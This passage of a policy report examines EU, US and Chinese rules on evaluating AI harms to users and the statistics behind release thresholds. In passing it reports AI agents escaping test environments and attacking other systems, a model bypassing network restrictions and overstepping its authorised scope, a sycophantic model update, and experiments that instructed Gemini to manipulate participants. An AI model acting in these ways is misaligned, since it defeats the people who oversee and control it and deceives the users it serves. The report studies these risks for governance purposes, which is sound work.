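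Time is also a constraint. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Kirk and colleagues' trial of a relationship-seeking chatbot had 20 weekday sessions, so a developer that took only the minimum would have just enough time for the sessions and none to recruit participants or analyse the results.

Developers must involve independent outsiders in the evaluations unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer searches early and fails to find anyone qualified. The Code also requires developers to set measurable risk levels for each of the four named risks. They must define these levels by the model's capabilities and may add other measures, so evidence about users is again optional.

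### Monitoring and incident reports after release

Signatories must monitor a model once it is on the market, and the monitoring may cover the model's capabilities, tendencies "and/or effects". A company that runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model within that product, which could bring in evidence from the human interaction layer. The Code suggests collecting users' feedback, talking to affected groups and supporting independent research, but again requires no particular method.

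Signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith. A company can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are much like the safe harbour researchers have asked for, but they apply to evaluators the company selects, and they give access to the models but not to records of how people use them.

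The duty to report serious incidents concerns users most directly. A signatory that learns its model was involved in someone's death, or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model led to one, must send the EU's AI Office a first report within 10 days. For serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, the limit is 15 days. The signatory must then investigate the causes, including what the model wrote and which safeguards failed.

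If these rules had applied to a death like Adam Raine's, the developer would have had to investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. But the duty starts only when there is an identifiable victim, so there might never be an incident to report if 10,000 people each saw a little less of their friends every month.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A developer with inadequate safety measures can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

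The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, so he may have seen the letters. One set of questions covered safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

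On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said investigations could follow.

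So far, the Commission has concentrated on security. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Virkkunen said in October that the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity. This focus is understandable after the Hugging Face attack, but the question about monitoring after release could also produce evidence about users. The Commission could ask each company what it measures about emotional reliance and how the figures have changed.

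The AI Office is still developing methods to evaluate social harms. The European Commission's tender notice *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* invited contractors to develop risk scenarios, thresholds and private evaluation tools, with separate contracts for harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical contract, which runs until the end of 2028. The Commission is also setting up secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

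Staffing may limit how much of this the AI Office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and others warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to check. AI companions may get more attention in future, as the Act's Advisory Forum discussed them in November as a possible subject for its advice.

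### European duties that reach users and society

The EU's broadest duty to evaluate social effects is in an older law, the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider effects on elections, public debate, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. Independent auditors check their compliance.

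This law covers the user and society layers and applies partly before release, but only to services that the Commission has designated. In January 2026, after sexualised images made with Grok spread on X, a designated service, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions. A small company that offered the same image tool through its own app would not have had to assess these risks under this law.

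The AI Act will also require some organisations to complete a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before using a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, a public agency that uses AI to decide who receives benefits, for example, will have to describe who could be harmed and how. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. The agency can complete one through analysis alone, without observing anyone who uses the system. The high-risk rules mostly don't cover general chatbots.

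Since August 2026, another part of the Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban does not require companies to test their chatbots, though a cautious company might do so to avoid breaking it. Besliu points out that proving a purpose to manipulate may require internal company documents, which regulators will struggle to get.

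The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid features that simulate personal relationships where these are likely to create emotional dependency (Zarkos 2026, *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*). Providers would also have to test and monitor their products, and could be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover (National Law Review, *EU KIDS Act*). Very large platforms would have to submit a compliance plan to the Commission and an independent auditor (Mondaq, *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*).

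If the EU adopts the proposal, someone will have to decide what "likely" means. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, one more adult showed a possible sign of dependency for every 23 who were given a relationship-seeking chatbot. A court might or might not consider that likely, and the trial included no children. The proposal would also exempt micro and small enterprises from some of the monitoring duties, which could exclude the makers of many companion apps.

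### Companion laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, mainly requires protocols and warnings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators of companion chatbots must have and publish procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis services. They must also make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Under the text in the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, people injured because an operator broke the law can sue.

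From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the report must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and its protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, which is the closest the law comes to requiring an evaluation.

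A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 users of one chatbot mention suicide and the operator detects 90 percent of them, so it reports 9,000 referrals. On another chatbot, 20,000 users mention suicide and the operator detects 30 percent, so it reports 6,000. The second operator reports fewer referrals, although it missed 14,000 people and the first missed 1,000.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law includes neither requirement. The audits would have checked whether operators followed the rules, not whether users were better or worse off.

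New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. Unlike California's law, it does not require an annual report. Neither state's law requires operators to find out whether the reminders reduce attachment, or whether users who get a hotline number call it.

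### American laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the results and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

However, it covers only "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 households over a year, the deaths would not count as one incident. An audit of a developer's compliance with these duties would therefore not need to examine emotional reliance or the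 effects of AI on jobs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on catastrophic harm. The state's governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before signing it. Both laws deal almost entirely with the capability layer, although a developer could choose to run a trial with people to estimate how much its model would help a terrorist.

### Questions from the US Federal Trade Commission

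In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, before and after release. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A company has to hand over its existing evaluations but does not have to make new ones. If it never measured attachment among teenagers, it can say so, and the FTC would learn of a gap that isn't disclosed in system cards.

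### China's rules on humanlike chatbots

China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. That is a much more direct duty to evaluate users than the American companion laws impose.

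The draft also required a security assessment when a provider launched humanlike features, changed them substantially, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would have covered how long people used the service, their ages, and how the provider identified and helped those at high risk. A provider has no usage data at launch, so this part of the assessment becomes informative only as the service grows. Providers must follow the final text, and its wording on dependence matters most, because a provider could meet a duty to assess every user with a few unvalidated automated labels.

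Assessing each user's emotions also puts their privacy at risk, because the company has to analyse intimate conversations and a government could demand the results. OpenAI and Anthropic published only totals from similar analyses, which is safer for users but would not let a provider help a particular person.

### What none of these laws requires

The table groups the main duties by what a company has to do. It leaves out the KIDS Act because it is still a proposal, and China's rules because the details above come from the draft.

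| Law | Main duty | Layer of the required evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Evaluate models for systemic risks | Capability, with user studies optional | Before and after release |
| EU AI Act and Code | Investigate and report serious incidents | Human interaction, where a user was harmed | After release |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Assess effects on people's rights in some high-risk uses | Human interaction and systemic | Before use |
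| EU Digital Services Act | Assess risks of very large platforms and search engines | Human interaction and systemic | Every year and before major new functions |
| California SB 243 | Keep a protocol, warn users, report referrals | Human interaction, but only a count | After release |
| New York companion law | Keep a protocol and warn users | None | During use |
| California SB 53 | Assess and disclose catastrophic risk | Mostly capability | Before or at release |

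None of these laws requires a developer to study how a new model affects real users before releasing it, or a company to follow users for months to see whether they become dependent or withdraw from their friends. Nor do they require a developer to estimate how much a release will add to unemployment or distrust of the news. The Digital Services Act comes closest, but a platform can meet its duty under the act with a written analysis and no experiment.

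A reasonable argument against filling these gaps by law is that the measures are immature. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed, and the AI Office has given its contractors until 2028 to work on sociotechnical risks. If lawmakers chose a test of emotional reliance now, developers would train their models to pass it, and the law might still require a poor test long after researchers had found a better one. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, partly to keep up with such changes.

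Mandates can also encourage box-ticking. A company can hire a consultant to write an impact assessment that nobody on its product team reads. A report that meets every legal requirement may make an unsafe product look safe. Large developers can also afford these assessments more easily than small ones.

These objections apply more strongly to a compulsory pass mark than to compulsory measurement. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies often don't evaluate unless they have to, so delaying requirements until methods improve may mean that few companies help to improve them. The Code requires the "state of the art" without naming a test, which leaves room for better methods but also lets a developer choose the evidence least likely to cause it trouble.

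California's first reports, due from July 2027, will give some indication of which problem is worse. If every operator submits a referral count and a copy of its protocol, but the Office of Suicide Prevention still can't tell which chatbots are safer, the critics will have been right about box-ticking. The state will then have to decide whether to require better evidence or drop the reporting requirement.

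## Can evidence about users and society decide whether a model is released?

California's first reports will describe chatbots that people have already been using for months. A company deciding whether to launch a model needs evidence before the launch, and it needs to know what result would change its decision.

A release threshold is a result, fixed in advance, that stops or permits a release. For example, a developer might decide not to launch a new voice if it makes more than 1 percent of users emotionally dependent. This rule provides a measure and a cut-off, but the developer must also know how often its test will wrongly stop or wrongly permit a launch, get the result before the launch date, and give someone the authority to cancel the launch.

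### Ruling out a rare harm

Error rates are the main obstacle when a harm is serious but rare. Suppose a developer wants to be confident that a chatbot causes psychotic episodes in fewer than 1 in 100,000 users. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the developer can reject any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate it can't reject is therefore the solution of:

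(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 users with no cases. Kirk and colleagues' trial of a relationship-seeking chatbot enrolled 2,028 people, so even with no cases it could only have ruled out rates above about 1 in 700.

In practice, 300,000 users may be too few. If the developer finds out about only half of the cases, it needs 600,000 users with no detected case to reach the same conclusion.

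The calculation also works only for harms that almost never happen without the chatbot. Suppose 20 in 100,000 people have a mental health crisis in a given month. About 60 of the 300,000 users would have one anyway, and the developer could not detect three more caused by the chatbot. Detecting a rise from 20 to 21 in 100,000 would take about 32 million people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two rates.

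### Opening a release in stages

No developer could realistically recruit 300,000 volunteers for a trial before release. But a company with 800 million weekly users could reach that many people by giving the new model to fewer than one in 2,000 of them. It could then widen access in steps and pause if serious cases appeared.

The table shows how three stopping rules would perform among the first 300,000 users if the developer found every case and considered a rate of 1 in a million acceptable and 1 in 100,000 too high.

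| The developer pauses after | Chance of a needless pause (true rate 1 in a million) | Chance of a justified pause (true rate 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The first case | 26% | 95% |
| The second case | 4% | 80% |
| The third case | 0.4% | 58% |

Pausing at the first case would interrupt a quarter of acceptable releases. Waiting for the second case avoids most of those mistakes but lets through one in five of the releases that are too dangerous. A developer can at least know these error rates beforehand, so a staged rollout can test whether a release is acceptable.

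Staged release is suited to detecting harms that appear quickly. If dependence takes six months to develop, each stage has to last at least that long, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Staged release is even less useful for detecting effects on society, because 300,000 users are too few to change a labour market or a country's trust in its newspapers.

### The people who go first

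A rule that pauses a staged release at the second case of harm takes effect only after two people have been harmed. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the second case would appear after about 20,000 users on average. Launching to 800 million people at once would harm about 80,000 of them at that rate. A staged release would spare many people, but the early users would take the risk for everyone else.

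Volunteers in a trial agree to take part, and an ethics board reviews the plan. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used small sums of money and invented products because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. A company can release the same model to millions of people without asking an ethics board, and those people may not know that they have a new version.

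A developer could make this fairer by telling early users what it is watching for, letting them return to the old version, and offering help to anyone who gets into difficulty. Deciding whether to include vulnerable people is harder. Leaving out teenagers and people in crisis protects them at first, but the developer learns nothing about the users most at risk until all of them have access.

### Manipulation in two companies' frameworks

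Manipulation is a useful test case because researchers have measured it in large experiments and two leading developers have made opposite decisions about it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the gravest risks, originally rated a model "Critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes this wording and criticises the company for dropping the threshold.

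The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* no longer tracks persuasion. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude most harms at the user and society layers, which tend to build up slowly. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

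OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework has three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other three risks it covers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, although under the EU's Code of Practice companies should define measurable levels for this risk too. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

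That view is reasonable for influence operations, because a company may recognise them only by comparing the activity of many accounts. But monitoring after a release can't prevent that release. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may restore a threshold.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the risks for which it defines a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches it.

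The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially" or for the alert threshold. Reaching the critical level wouldn't necessarily stop a release either. Google could go ahead if an unnamed "governance function" judged that safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. Google may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so each company could use the others' releases to justify its own.

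### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google had already published some of the results in the model card, so a developer can report a large study of users when it releases a model.

Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups and not to deceive anyone in the other. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

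Afterwards, participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to support a cause or try a supplement. The causes and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

Gemini changed minds and behaviour most in finance, where both versions outperformed the cards on three of the four outcomes. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs. Results for participants in India also differed from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested only British volunteers on health questions could have badly misjudged the model's influence in other subjects and countries.

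In the policy study, the researchers also used a language model to detect manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in Gemini's replies. It found them in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and 8.8 percent when it was not. Yet the effects on people's views and actions did not differ significantly between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, although this doesn't show that they caused it.

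With a threshold based on the number of manipulative replies, one version would therefore have passed and the other failed, even though they influenced people about equally. Akbulut and colleagues still consider manipulation wrong in itself, because it bypasses people's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. A developer could use the number of manipulative replies to limit manipulative behavior by the model, but not to predict how many people will change their minds.

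### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, before and after a text conversation.

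| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

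AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

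Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation.

### Do these results yield a cut-off?

Neither team proposes a cut-off, and their results show why choosing one is difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models that people could already use, so a rule against models that out-persuade experts would have required companies to withdraw products. Or a company could have passed by making the replies both shorter and slower, since the two limits together removed AI's lead over the coached debaters.

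A fixed number of points has a different problem, because the result depends on when the evaluator measures attitudes. With a limit of 5 points, AI would fail straight after the conversation and pass several months later. OpenAI's old "Critical" level was much higher, as it required AI to persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Of the people who opposed a policy at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, which is a lot but far from "almost anyone", and they weren't acting against their own interests.

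Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change after talking to Gemini with the odds after reading the cards. If a limit were set on the odds ratio, how much persuasion it allowed would depend heavily on how persuasive the cards were. An odds ratio of 2 means that Gemini changes the minds of 18 percent of people if the cards change 10 percent, and 57 percent if the cards change 40 percent.

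The most practical option is to compare a new model with the one it replaces, using the same topics and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate AI's lead to within about 1.5 points with about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. A developer could run a study of that size before launch and investigate any model that was, say, at least 3 points more persuasive than its predecessor. The developer would also need to keep one old model as a fixed reference, because otherwise five releases in a row could each add 2.9 points without being investigated.

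Even this would be a threshold for persuasion, and persuading someone to support a children's charity isn't harmful. A test of harm would have to measure whether a model can lead people to believe something false or make choices they later regret. Researchers can ethically run such a test only when the stakes are low.

Estimating the effect on society also requires knowing how many people will have such conversations. If the lasting effect is 1.9 points, average opinion moves by about 0.1 points when 5 percent of voters have one and by about 1 point when half do. A developer can measure the lasting effect before release but can only guess at the share of voters who will have these conversations.

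### What has held releases back

In 2026, OpenAI slowed or stopped work on several models because of what they did in tests or during training. In August, OpenAI concluded within days, from internal evaluations and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it strengthened its safeguards in response.

In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now also requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public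 release.

OpenAI can also act quickly when a model misbehaves during training. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes a new control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. No comparable response exists for harms that take months to appear in users' lives.

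Evidence from users led OpenAI to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but only after launch. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. That gives expert testers' doubts more weight. But the promise sets no threshold for blocking a launch, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it.

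OpenAI's rules for model behaviour now include "human agency" among five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but the company concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated rules. Such a value gives developers a goal but doesn't specify how far a model can fall short of it before they must stop its release.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. Applying the same caution to rare harms among users would block every model, because no trial before release could rule out harm at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A workable rule would allow a limited release despite uncertainty and require evidence before each expansion.

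### Who should set the limit?

Statistics can't determine what rate of harm is acceptable. Even with a limit of one seriously harmed user per 100,000, a chatbot with 800 million users could seriously harm 8,000 people.

A developer that sets its own limit can choose one it expects to meet, or change it when a rival launches first. A public body would avoid this conflict of interest but might take longer to decide. Users' views also matter because they bear the risk, and some would accept more of it for a product that helps them.

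Someone also has to enforce the limit. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In August 2026, the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The reorganisation shows how easily a company can change who does this work, though it may not have weakened the safeguards.

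### Gaming the test and the cost of delay

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a release depended on the share of manipulative replies, developers would train models to produce fewer of them, and Gemini's results suggest that this might not make the models less influential. Measures of what people believe and do are harder to game, but a developer could still test its model on a topic where people rarely change their minds, or compare it with unusually persuasive cards. An outside evaluator could prevent this by choosing the topics, participants and comparison, and keeping them secret until the developer has finished training.

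Delay can also cause harm. Suppose the current model causes 3 serious cases a month per 100,000 users and its replacement would cause 2. A developer with a strict limit of 1 would hold the replacement back. If the developer had 100 million users, the delay would lead to about 1,000 more serious cases a month. A threshold should therefore account for what people will use in the meantime. This argument is weaker for a new kind of product, such as a first companion app for teenagers, because waiting leaves its future users no worse off than they are now.

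### The comparison with drug trials

Drug companies face a similar problem. They usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then often several thousand before a regulator decides whether they can sell it. If 3,000 people take the drug in a trial and none has a serious reaction, the trial can rule out only serious reaction rates above about 1 in 1,000, so regulators continue to watch for rarer side effects after approval.

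AI developers could copy drug trials by increasing the number of users gradually and letting an outside body decide on release. But unlike an approved drug, a chatbot may change every few weeks, and each change could make the earlier evidence out of date. People also use the same chatbot for homework, relationship problems and tax returns, for as many hours as they like, whereas doctors prescribe a drug for a particular condition at a known dose. And a drug trial follows the people who take the drug, so a similar trial of a chatbot would miss a young person who never uses it but can't find a first job because employers use it.
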